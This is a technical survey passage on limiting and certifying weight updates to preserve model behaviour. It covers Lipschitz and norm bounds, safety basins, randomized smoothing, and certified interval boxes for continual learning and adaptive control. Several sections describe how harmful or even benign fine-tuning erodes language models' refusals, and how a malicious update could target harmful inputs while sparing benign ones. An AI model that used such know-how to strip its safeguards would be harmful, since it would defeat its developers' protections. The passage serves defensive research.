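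A low Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't protect a classifier on its own. Dividing all the classifier's scores by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times less sensitive, but also makes its margins 1,000 times smaller, so the safe radius stays the same. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) likewise relates the margin, measured in the outputs, to a complexity measure computed from the weights. That paper and Neyshabur and colleagues' theorem are about accuracy on unseen data, but a safety radius depends on the same two quantities.

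### Why the bound fails for large models

A language model does not meet the theorem's conditions, and the theorem is hard to extend to one. Attention has no global Lipschitz bound because it multiplies quantities computed from the input by one another, so it becomes more sensitive as the input grows. Each shortcut connection can double the sensitivity, so a model with 64 of them could have a bound of 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, even if no block amplified its input by itself.

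Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is intractable for large networks, so researchers usually multiply or add bounds for the components. This assumes that the signal leaving each layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which rarely holds through dozens of layers.

One remedy is to train the model under a Lipschitz limit from the start. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). They limited the spectral norm of the weight matrices after every training step, in some versions with a fast approximation to singular-value clipping. They also replaced each shortcut with a weighted average of the block's input and output, rescaled attention and removed the usual normalization layers.

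The limit did little harm to performance on small networks. An image classifier trained with it had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for a conventional classifier with the same accuracy of about 45 per cent. The classifier trained with the limit also kept its accuracy better when the experimenters altered the images to cause errors.

The results were much worse for a 145-million-parameter transformer trained to predict the next token of internet text. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, it predicted 21.2 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 per cent for the unconstrained baseline. Newhouse and colleagues matched the baseline only by loosening the limits on the weights and training on four times as much text, and the bound then rose to 10²⁶⁴. A bound of that size on sensitivity to the weights would limit updates to around 10⁻²⁶⁴, far too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

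In practice, the model's largest activation (internal value) in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Ordinary operation is therefore very far from the formula's worst case, although an attacker who chooses the update isn't limited to ordinary operation. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that a different architecture, or something better than a global Lipschitz bound, might close the gap. Until then, the method gives useful guarantees only with a large loss of capability, and a developer who wants to protect an existing model would have to retrain it.

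### What dimension does to a box

A limit on each parameter can look strict and still allow a very large update, because the corners of a box in many dimensions lie far from its centre. With a billion parameters, limiting each change to 0.001 still allows an update with an L2 norm of about 32. If the L2 norm is limited to 1 instead, and all the parameters change by the same amount, each can move by only about 0.00003.

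In the refusal example, suppose a request has a billion features of equal size and a total length of 1, and the model refuses it with a score of 0.2. The safe L2 radius is 0.2, the same as with two features. The safe half-width of a box is 0.2 divided by the sum of the features' absolute values. That sum is about 31,600, so the safe half-width is about 0.0000063, and a box of half-width 0.001 is roughly 160 times too wide. A half-width that was safe for a small model may therefore be unsafe for a larger one.

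Most updates that satisfy a per-weight bound have far less effect than the worst one. If every weight in a square layer with 12,288 rows changes by 0.001 with the same sign, the update's spectral norm is 12.3. With random signs it is about 0.22, although the largest entry and the Frobenius norm are the same in both cases. Testing with random updates would therefore underestimate the worst case.

### Weight distance and change in function

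Experiments on trained models confirm that the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained language models to refuse harmful requests, either by updating all the weights or by training low-rank adapters. In most layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter updates had larger Frobenius norms than the full-weight updates.

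Yet the adapters interfered less with ordinary use. Mou and colleagues gave the models benign requests and attempts to get round their safety training, and recorded the hidden states, the vectors passed between layers. Compared with full training, the adapters shifted these vectors less on the benign requests and more on the attacks. When the training data consisted only of harmful requests and refusals, full training cut Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.5 to 9.3, partly because the model had begun to refuse harmless questions. Training an adapter cut the score only to 53.5. Both methods reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 18.3 per cent to below 0.5 per cent.

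A norm limit between the two sizes would have clipped the adapter and left the more damaging update unchanged. Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to direction. The adapters responded most strongly to inputs nearly at right angles to those that most strongly activated the original weight matrices. On this account, benign requests barely activate the adapter, as with the update of length 10 in the refusal example. The measurements fit this explanation, though they don't rule out others. A malicious update could have the same geometry and barely affect benign inputs while strongly affecting the inputs that matter.

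The size of the weight changes had some relevance in these experiments. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the weights less than refusal training did, shifted the hidden states less, and improved safety less.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, took three fine-tuning updates to Qwen2.5-7B, rescaled them to the same length and measured how the model changed along each direction. An official update, trained on data similar to the original, preserved safety over a wide range. An update from a general instruction dataset had a narrower safe range. Ten steps of training on harmful examples gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly, but scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up, so tests of general ability would not have revealed the damage.

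A measure of how much the outputs change should predict forgetting better than weight distance does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared several measures in a small network that could recognize clothes and tell even digits from odd ones. They trained it further on the digits and recorded how much it forgot about the clothes. Three measures of weight change accounted for 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The one that weighted each parameter by its estimated influence on the old task did no better than the spectral norm.

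The best predictor of forgetting was KL divergence, which measures how far the updated model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Measured on the digits, it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation. In language models, it accounted for 71 per cent.

Later work suggests that KL divergence is a less dependable predictor of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested how the two were related in two language models. Larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one training dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. Neither result is firm, because each correlation was based on only six fine-tuned models. More generally, *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out that such measures describe behaviour on a particular set of inputs, and that restricting changes to sensitive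 parameters may not preserve behaviour on other inputs.

Counting the changed parameters is even less reliable. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for the model's own answers, changes relatively few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the bfloat16 number format, which rounded small changes away. The same training in a 32-bit format performed equally well, but the updates were no longer sparse. A limit on the number of changed parameters (an L0 limit) could therefore accept or reject an update depending on the number format used to store it.

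### Setting a radius from benign updates

The simplest way for a developer to choose the limit is to produce many acceptable updates, measure their norms and set the limit near the top of the range. If the limit is the largest of 99 norms and the next update comes from the same process, the chance that its norm exceeds the limit is at most 1 per cent.

A limit chosen this way should seldom interfere with ordinary updates, and it catches abnormally large ones, such as those from a training run that has diverged. It gives no assurance of stopping harmful updates of normal size. In the refusal example, a limit based on the harmless update of length 10 would admit the harmful one of length 0.25.

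Even updates from benign data may be unsafe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on benign datasets weakened language models' safeguards. In one case that Chen and colleagues describe, a single pass through a general instruction dataset raised a model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. A developer can discard the runs that fail a safety test before setting the limit, but the bound will still allow any of those updates whose norm is within the limit.

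Another empirical starting point for the radius is how far random changes can move the weights before safety degrades. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around an aligned model in which random changes leave its safety intact, and beyond which safety drops abruptly. *AsFT* defines the basin along two random directions, as the range in which the attack success rate stays below a threshold. The edge of the basin is a reasonable upper limit for the radius because even random updates do damage beyond it, but this doesn't show that deliberately chosen updates inside the basin are safe.

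### Setting a radius from a margin

Margins give a stronger basis for choosing the bound, provided there is a proven limit on the model's sensitivity. The developer measures the margin of each correct decision on a test set, chooses a value that most of these margins exceed, and calculates the largest update that cannot reduce a margin of that size to zero. Suppose 990 of 1,000 harmful requests have a refusal margin above 1. In the ten-layer network whose layers have norm 2, a limit of 0.00005 per layer then guarantees that the model still refuses at least 990 of them after any permitted update.

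The guarantee covers those 1,000 requests. Extending it to others requires either a statistical argument that future requests resemble the tested ones or a proof that covers a whole range of inputs. If the developer estimates the sensitivity from a sample of updates, the estimate may be too low, because an untested update may have a larger effect.

A 500-token reply from a language model involves 500 choices, and the smallest margin among them determines how large an update can be before the text might change. Most such changes would be harmless, but a few tokens can determine whether the model refuses. Chen and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples, and it quickly learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", after which its safeguards failed. A safety margin should therefore apply to the choice between refusing and complying, which is harder to define than the choice of a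 single token.

### Setting a radius from a proof

The most direct method is to start with the harm to be avoided and work out how much error is permissible. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, did this for a neural network that imitates a slower controller. They first choose an error ε and design the original controller so that the system stays within its safety constraints even if every control action is off by as much as ε. The network's actions must then stay within ε of the original controller's.

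Suppose the network's error is at most ε₀ on its training examples. The error between examples can grow no faster than the two controllers' Lipschitz constants allow. It therefore remains below ε if every state has a training example within a distance of

(ε − ε₀) / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and the network. With ε = 0.1, ε₀ = 0.02 and constants that sum to 8, the distance is 0.01. The example must also lie in the same region of smooth behaviour as the state, because the original controller can change abruptly between regions.

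Alsmeier and colleagues' result limits the network's output error and does not cover weight updates, but it could help set a limit on them. If a deployed network has a proven error of at most 0.06 and the system tolerates 0.1, an update may change the control action by up to 0.04. A bound on the network's sensitivity to its weights converts that 0.04 into a maximum norm for the update. The physical constraints are then guaranteed to hold, provided the model of the system is right and the Lipschitz constants are valid. A constant obtained by comparing the controller's actions at a finite number of states could be too low.

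Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee for language models by adding random noise to the weights and averaging the score over the noisy copies. The average changes gradually as the weights move, even if the score of an individual copy changes abruptly. A standard result for normally distributed noise makes this precise. If the average score is p and each weight's noise has standard deviation σ, then after any update of length r the average is at least

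Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose the noisy copies refuse 99 per cent of harmful requests and σ is 0.01. The formula guarantees that they still refuse at least 91 per cent after any update of length 0.01, and at least 50 per cent after any update of length 0.023. In a model with seven billion parameters, the noise has a length of about 840. The noisy copies therefore refuse 99 per cent of harmful requests despite random changes about 36,000 times as long as the longest update for which the formula guarantees a 50 per cent refusal rate.

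This proof does not need a layer-by-layer sensitivity bound, so depth does not weaken it. However, it covers the average over noisy copies, and users would have to run such copies to benefit. The radius is also too small for most practical updates. Adapters fine-tuned on single passages for Qwen3-8B had an average norm of 8.5, more than 300 times the length at which the guarantee falls to one half. Interval bounds, which track ranges of weights through a particular network, can certify larger regions in some smaller models.

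## Computing a region in which every model passes a stated test

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start with a test that a model must pass, then search for a large set of parameter vectors that all provably pass it. An update may come from any source, as long as a program moves the updated parameters into that set before anyone uses the model. The approaches described so far instead start with the shape of the allowed set and then work out what could go wrong inside it.

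### A region defined by its test

They call such a set a locally invariant domain. For a model with parameters θ, it is a connected region T (a region in one piece) that contains θ and in which every parameter vector θ′ satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

The test, described earlier, is that the average of the error score φ must not exceed the threshold δ. A region consisting of θ alone qualifies but permits no updates, so the goal is to find the largest region that qualifies. If one region contains another, its best model for the next task is at least as good as the best one in the smaller region.

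Finding the largest region exactly is intractable. The set of passing parameter vectors can have any shape, in as many dimensions as the model has parameters, and checking one candidate region means finding the worst of infinitely many models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search only among boxes, which can be described with two numbers per parameter, and replace the exact worst case with an upper bound that is quick to compute. Both steps can make the region smaller than necessary, but neither can cause it to include a failing model. They also estimate the average error from a finite set of examples, which requires a correction for sampling error.

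These boxes can have a different width for each parameter, unlike the ones discussed so far. In the refusal example, the weights were (1, 0.1), the harmful request had features (0.1, 1), and the model refused it with a score of 0.2. If the weights can move by up to r₁ and r₂, the model keeps refusing as long as 0.1r₁ + r₂ stays below 0.2. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, each must stay below about 0.182. A box with r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0.1 just reaches the same limit but has about three times the area, because the first weight has little influence on this request and can move further before the model stops refusing.

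### Passing ranges through a network

To certify a box, a program has to bound the outputs of every model in the box at once. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each weight with its range. The first layer turns the input, a list of numbers, into a list of ranges. Each later layer multiplies the ranges it receives by its own weight ranges, up to the final scores.

To add two ranges, the program adds their lower ends and their upper ends. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. Suppose a toy network multiplies an input of 1 by w₁, between 1.9 and 2.1, and then by w₂, between 2.9 and 3.1. The four products are 5.51, 5.89, 6.09 and 6.51, so the exact range of the output is 5.51 to 6.51.

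A real layer involves millions of such products, and comparing four candidates for each would be slow on hardware built for matrix multiplication. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster rule from the mathematician Siegfried Rump, which describes a matrix of ranges by its centre and its radius. If A and B have centres A_μ and B_μ and radii A_r and B_r, every possible product lies within

A_μB_μ ± (|A_μ|B_r + A_r|B_μ| + A_rB_r).

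This takes four ordinary matrix multiplications, so certifying an example takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model on it. In the toy network, the centres are 2 and 3 and both radii are 0.1. The rule gives 6 ± 0.51, or 5.49 to 6.51, which is slightly too wide at the lower end because the rule always centres its range on the product of the centres, 6, whereas the exact range is centred on 6.01.

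An activation function follows each multiplication. If it is monotonic, meaning that its output never falls as its input rises, the program can apply it to both ends of the range. This works for ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and for tanh. It fails for GELU, a common choice in language models, which dips to about −0.17 before it rises. For the range from −2 to 0, for example, the program would get about −0.05 and 0 at the ends, miss the dip between them, and give a false guarantee. It would have to check for the minimum separately. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assume monotonic functions but note that the assumption can be relaxed.

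At the end, each possible answer has a range of scores. If the lowest score for the correct answer is higher than the highest score for every other answer, every model in the box gets that example right. The share of examples that pass this check is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for every model in the box.

### Where the bound loses precision

Interval arithmetic can make ranges too wide but never too narrow. Every model in a certified box therefore passes on the tested examples, but the program may also reject a box in which every model passes.

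The interval rule gives ranges that are too wide mainly because it treats related quantities as independent. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two units copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The difference is 0 for every model in the box, but the interval rule lets each copy vary separately and computes a range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the final score is h − h + 0.1 and must stay positive, every model passes, but the certificate fails because the computed lower bound is −0.1.

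*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to enclose all the parameters that a training run might produce, and identifies this independence assumption as a source of significant error. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that the errors compound because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees. Rotation preserves lengths, so each layer's Lipschitz constant is 1, but the interval rule widens each range by a factor of 1.41 per layer. After ten layers, the computed ranges are 32 times as wide as the original ranges, although the true ranges are back to their original width.

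The bound loses more precision when it combines examples, because it uses the worst model for each example separately, whereas a real model has the same weights for all of them. Suppose a weight w lies between −1 and 1, and the model gets the first example right if w is above −0.5 and the second if w is below 0.5. Some values of w fail the first example and others fail the second, so the guaranteed accuracy is zero. But no value fails both, so the true minimum accuracy is 50 per cent.

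The compounding affects early layers most. A range on a first-layer weight widens as it passes through every later layer, while a range on a last-layer weight goes straight into the scores. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the search to give the later layers wider ranges, and in a sufficiently deep network the early layers may be effectively frozen. Some of this restriction is warranted, since an early change can have a large effect. The rest comes from the looseness of the arithmetic and rules out updates that would have been safe.

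### Searching for a large box

Let α stand for the lower and upper limits of the box, |T(α)| for its size and φ̄(α) for the interval bound on its average error. The program has to make |T(α)| as large as possible while keeping φ̄(α) at or below δ. A standard technique combines the two aims in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(α, λ) = |T(α)| + λ(δ − φ̄(α)).

The number λ, which cannot be negative, acts as a price on error. The program alternates between adjusting the price and adjusting the box:

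λ ← max(0, λ + η_d(φ̄(α) − δ))

α ← α + η_p∇_αL(α, λ),

where η_d and η_p are step sizes. While the box passes with room to spare, the price falls and the box grows. If the error bound exceeds δ, the price rises until shrinking the box is worthwhile. (The paper prints both updates with the opposite signs, which contradicts the problem it states.) A further step keeps the original parameters inside the box.

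This method needs a test that changes smoothly, but accuracy jumps whenever an answer flips from right to wrong. The search therefore uses soft accuracy, the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This can differ from accuracy. For example, if a model choosing between two answers gives the correct one a probability of 1 on six examples and 0.49 on the other four, its soft accuracy is about 80 per cent, but it gets only 60 per cent of the examples right.

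For this reason the program computes a certificate after the search, using the interval bound on the true test. The guarantee depends only on this calculation. A search that stops early or goes wrong may produce a box that is small or fails certification, but it does not invalidate a valid certificate.

Which box is largest also depends on how one measures size. In the refusal example, the box with the greatest area has half-widths 1 and 0.1. If size means the sum of the widths, the best box has half-widths 2 and 0, so the weight that matters less gets the whole allowance and the other can't change. Both boxes are symmetric around the anchor. Without that restriction, the upper limits could increase indefinitely, because raising either weight only strengthens the refusal. A model that refuses everything would pass this test, so the developer would also have to test that the model answers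 harmless requests.

Something similar happened in one search that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues examined. The box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for the next task had appeared early. Later steps seemed to widen the ranges for weights that contributed little to the output while keeping the decisive weights almost fixed. They therefore stop the search early and save several boxes along the way, each with its own certificate. On one benchmark, they ran the search for 200 steps and saved a box every 20.

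### Moving an update into the region

Projecting onto a box means clamping each parameter, here to its own limits. The program can do this after every training step, with any training algorithm.

With several saved boxes, the program also has to choose one. It can choose the box that moves the proposed parameters least, or the one that gives the lowest error on the new task's current batch of examples. Suppose the refusal model has two saved boxes, one with half-widths 1 and 0.1 and the other with half-widths 2 and 0, and the proposed update is (1.5, 0.05). The first box turns it into (1, 0.05) and the second into (1.5, 0). The second result is nearer to the proposed update, but the first could be much better if the new task depends on the second weight.

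A model that learns several tasks in succession needs a region that protects all of them. After the second task, the program computes a new box around the current parameters and intersects it with the old one. If the first box lets a weight range from 0 to 1 and the second from 0.7 to 1.3, the weight can now range from 0.7 to 1. As long as the model passes the new test, its parameters lie in both boxes, so the intersection can't be empty. However, it can shrink almost to a point as tasks accumulate, because each intersection is never larger than the box before it.

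The program can restore some of that freedom by using stored examples from earlier tasks to compute a new box around the current parameters in which every model passes all the tests. This box may extend beyond the old one, which covered only part of the safe set. Resetting the anchor is safer here than with a norm ball, because every model in the new region must pass the same tests as before. The stored data is the weak point, because the paper's procedure draws only 200 examples from each task when it recomputes a box.

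### What the experiments certified

The first benchmark, Split-MNIST, divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which a small network learns one after another. In the easiest of three versions, the network is given the pair each image comes from. In another, it classifies the digit as odd or even. In the hardest, it identifies the digit from among all those seen so far. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified the whole network, which had two convolutional layers and a final dense layer, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

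They compared it with two established methods that reduce forgetting but guarantee nothing. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, while Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the model to keep its old outputs on new data. All the methods did well when the network was given the pair. In the harder versions, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, but the certified method remained competitive. It also forgot less of the first task in the odd-or-even version. With 15,000 stored examples, it did better in the hardest version than A-GEM, which replays old data.

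Split-CIFAR10 does the same with small photographs of animals and vehicles, using a larger network, ResNet18. The whole network was trained on the first task. After that, only the classifier at the end could change, and the certificates cover only that classifier. When the model had to tell animals from vehicles, the certified method was more accurate than the other methods. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved, as expected of a worst-case figure.

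Two further experiments used language models. In the first, five models from different developers turned online comments into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a linear layer on the Jigsaw dataset to recognize hate speech from these embeddings, then certified a region for that layer. They then updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets while keeping it inside the region. The specification was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on hateful and harmless comments so that the rarer kind counts equally. In the second experiment, they classified sentiment as negative, neutral or positive, first in English and then in other languages.

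The certificates guaranteed useful minimum accuracies on the original data. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than the baseline's and sometimes at least as high. The hate-speech comparison is hard to interpret because the baseline was EWC with embeddings from a single model, M2-BERT. A classifier with better embeddings might beat it with or without restricted updates.

These experiments certify a linear layer on frozen embeddings, not a model that generates text, so they don't show whether such a model would keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. The certificate also holds only for those embeddings, so a new version of the embedding model would require a new certificate.

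A linear layer on fixed inputs is also the easiest case for interval arithmetic. Each score is a sum of terms that vary over separate ranges, so its bound is exact, and no later layers widen it. The good results here are therefore weak evidence that the method would work for updates throughout a deep network.

### Leaving room for the next task

A certified region guarantees performance on the old task but not on the new one. On Split-MNIST, in the version where the network has to name the digit, a model confined to an ordinary certified region reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on the second task. Such a region may contain no model that passes both tests, either because no such model exists or because it lies outside the region, and the certificate can't be used to tell which.

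Part of the difficulty was that the starting model, after learning two digits, predicted them so confidently that its parameters had to move a long way before it would predict any other digit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for confident predictions on random noise.

They also tried to widen the box where the new task would need it by freezing some of the weights. Every weight that can vary uses up part of the error allowance, so freezing one leaves more for the rest. Suppose 1,000 weights have equal influence on a score and their combined effect can be at most 1. If each can move by 0.001 when all of them vary, freezing 825 lets each of the remaining 175 move by 0.0057.

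This helps most if the developer has a few examples of the next task (a "lookahead buffer" in the paper). The program can then estimate how much each weight matters to that task and freeze those that matter least. The table gives accuracy on the second task, averaged over 15 runs, for two ways of estimating importance. Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and synaptic intelligence measures how much each weight contributed to reducing the error during training.

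| Share of weights frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 82.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 85% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The improvement from 0.20 to 0.73 depends on freezing close to the right share of the weights. Freezing 90 per cent instead of 82.5 per cent loses most of the gain, and freezing 95 per cent is worse than freezing none. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.15 at the best setting. Without any data from the next task, the program can only freeze the weights that matter most to the old task, and the best accuracy was then 0.39. Freezing half the weights this way reduced accuracy to 0.14.

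In some applications, a developer can realistically know something about the next task. A maker of diagnostic software who plans to add a disease may already have some images of it. A company that publishes a model for unknown customers has no such sample, so the regions it can offer may leave little room for the changes those customers want to make.

### InterContiNet and the cost of certification

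The idea of certifying a box of weights is older. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, a method in which each task's box lies inside the boxes of all earlier tasks. The method uses boxes because they are easy to intersect one parameter at a time, while finding the overlap of arbitrarily shaped regions is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

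InterContiNet learns each task in two phases. First it trains the centre of the box in the ordinary way, using a tanh function to keep it inside the previous box. Then it sets the widths to the largest values that keep the new box inside the previous one, and shrinks them until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. In one experiment, a network reached 95.3 per cent on its first task and the fraction was 95 per cent, so accuracy on that task could never fall below about 90.5 per cent. With the fraction set at only 5 per cent, accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90 per cent throughout, far above the guaranteed level.

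This procedure stops at a box that passes and doesn't search for the largest. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes tended to collapse and that training was numerically unstable. They point out that the learning rates for the widths ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the region could shrink to nothing over a long series of tasks, though it didn't in a test with 20 tasks. They also note that their guarantees apply to the training examples, and that their method can't handle batch normalization, a common layer type that depends on running averages that later training would change.

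Despite its hard limits, InterContiNet did worse than LwF on Split-CIFAR10 when the network was told which task each image came from, averaging 72.6 per cent against LwF's 93.0. LwF limits changes to the outputs and lets the weights move freely. Wołczyk and colleagues regard its success as a strong reason to study limits on outputs.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also compared running times, for learning two Split-MNIST tasks with one region computed in between.

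| Method | Total time (seconds) | Time spent computing the region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.1 | none |
| EWC | 15.2 | none |
| LwF | 15.0 | none |
| A-GEM | 20.3 | none |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | 43.2 | 12.9 |
| InterContiNet | 70.1 | 51.8 |

The method took 27 seconds longer than ordinary training. They attribute most of this extra time to computing the region, but that step took only 13 seconds. Much of the remainder probably comes from clamping at every step and choosing among saved boxes. This matters to a developer planning many updates, because the region is computed only once, while the rest of the extra time recurs with each update.

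### Certifying the output of a hypernetwork

*HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) moves the boxes from the weights to the input of a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork turns each task's embedding, a short list of numbers, into weights for the model that does the task. If each number becomes a range, interval arithmetic turns the embedding into a box of weights. Training can then adjust a short list of ranges instead of one range for every weight.

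This offers a way to certify a generator of updates. If the hypernetwork is fixed and its input must stay within a box, interval arithmetic gives a weight box that contains everything it can produce. A certificate for that weight box then covers every permitted input. But the weight box is likely to be much too large. The weights produced by a hypernetwork with ten inputs have at most ten degrees of freedom, while the box lets every weight vary independently.

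HINT was much more accurate than InterContiNet when both methods were told which task each input came from. It averaged 90.9 per cent against 72.6 on Split-CIFAR10, and 79.2 against 42.0 on 20 tasks drawn from the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100. But in that setting the hypernetwork could generate different weights for each task, so HINT didn't need a single set of weights that worked for all of them. When Krukowski and colleagues intersected the embedding boxes on CIFAR-100 to produce such a set, its accuracy was only about 15 per cent.

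A more serious problem for safety is that the hypernetwork itself keeps learning. Suppose it multiplies an embedding of 1 by 2 to produce a weight of 2, and the certified range for that weight is 1.9 to 2.1. If training on the next task changes the multiplier to 2.3, the same embedding produces a weight of 2.3, which is outside the certified range even though the embedding is still inside its box.

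Krukowski and colleagues penalize changes in the hypernetwork's outputs for old embeddings during training. The penalty discourages these changes but doesn't rule them out, and they say their guarantee holds only while the penalty remains effective. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because they consider it not strictly sound without hard constraints on updates to the hypernetwork. The developer could close this gap by freezing the hypernetwork once the boxes are certified, or by clamping the weights it generates for each old task to the box certified for that task.

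### Tighter bounds and larger models

Verification researchers have tighter tools than interval arithmetic, but they developed them mainly to check whether a fixed model gives safe outputs for a range of inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes linear relaxation as the basis of the best current methods. Linear relaxation bounds each hidden value above and below with linear formulas in the input, rather than with two numbers. Two copies of the same value then have the same formulas, so subtracting one from the other can give zero. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, states that such relaxations typically give tighter bounds than intervals.

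Applying this to weights is harder. When only the input varies, each layer multiplies uncertain values by known weights, which is a linear operation. If the weights vary too, both are uncertain, so every layer needs a further approximation even before its activation function.

*InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with HINT, protects behaviour without propagating ranges through the whole network. It records the range of internal values that earlier tasks produced at a given layer, then computes how much an update could change the layer's output anywhere in that range. For a single linear layer, interval arithmetic gives this exactly. The method adds the result to the training loss as a penalty, and a theorem bounds the change in the layer's output, with a tighter bound when the final penalty is smaller.

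The method avoids compounding errors, but its guarantee covers each layer of the classifier separately, not the model as a whole. The protected range also leaves out the extremes of each internal value. After the last task of one benchmark, 96 to 97 per cent of the individual values from earlier tasks were still within range, but few inputs would have had all their values in range at once. The limit on the change weakens outside the range.

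For a larger model, Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, used a ball around the current parameters, with a radius equal to the safety margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. The test used low-rank adapters with 147,456 parameters for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million. The check accepted 35 per cent of the safe updates. The claim that it accepts no unsafe ones depends on a Lipschitz constant that Scrivens estimated but did not prove. With proven constants, the guarantee covered only updates of up to 17,408 parameters. "Safety" in the GPT-2 test meant perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so the result does not directly address harmful answers.

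Scrivens also gives a theoretical reason to prefer proofs to detectors that classify updates as safe or unsafe. If safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features a detector uses, it can avoid unsafe updates only by rejecting most safe ones. In one calculation, a system proposes a million updates and may accept one unsafe update on average over the whole series. The best possible detector would then accept about 87 safe updates, compared with about 500,000 for a verifier. The second figure assumes that the verifier keeps accepting half of the safe updates indefinitely, which is optimistic for a region around a fixed anchor, where useful updates may run out.

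*SafeAdapt* (2026), the most direct successor to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method, applies their certified boxes and clamping to agents that learn by trial and error.

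## Applying certified regions to controllers and agents that keep learning

Control engineers confined learned parameters to a fixed set decades before anyone certified regions for neural networks. An adaptive controller estimates the properties of a machine while running it and acts on its latest estimate, so a bad update can make the machine unstable almost at once.

### Keeping an estimate near the truth

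Consider a machine whose state y should stay near zero and follows

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + d(t),

where u is the control action, d is noise and a is an unknown constant. With an estimate â, the controller sets u = −â·y, which leaves (a − â)·y + d. It can then re-estimate a from what happened, but noise shifts the new estimate by d/y. If a is 1.5, y is 0.1 and the noise is 0.11, the new estimate is 2.6. Engineers who know that a lies between 0 and 2 can replace 2.6 with 2, which cuts the error from 1.1 to 0.5.

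This works in any number of dimensions if the set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Projection onto a convex set that contains the true parameters never moves the estimate further from them. Miller (2017), in *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited*, built a stability proof on this fact. After each observation, his controller makes the smallest change to its estimate that would explain the observation, then projects the estimate onto a bounded convex set S. If φ lists the machine's recent outputs and control actions, then

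‖φ(k)‖ ≤ cλ^(k−t₀)·‖φ(t₀)‖ + Σ cλ^(k−1−j)·(|r(j)| + |d(j)|),

where the sum runs over the steps j from t₀ to k−1, r comes from the path the machine should follow, and λ is below 1. The influence of the starting state and of each burst of noise therefore fades by a constant factor per step. The proof assumes that the machine is linear, that its true parameters lie in S, and that the design rule yields a controller for every parameter vector in S.

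Controllers that adjust continuously use a gentler version, which Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2011) analysed in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*. The operator leaves updates alone while the estimate is inside an inner set, removes part of any outward movement between the inner set and an outer one, and removes all of it at the outer edge. With radii of 1 and 1.1, an estimate of length 1.05 loses 49 per cent of its outward movement.

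The usual stability argument tracks a quantity V, which adds the squared control error to the squared distance between the estimated parameters θ and the true ones θ*. Engineers choose the raw update v so that V can't grow. Projection changes V's rate of growth by a positive multiple of

(θ − θ*)ᵀ(Proj(v) − v),

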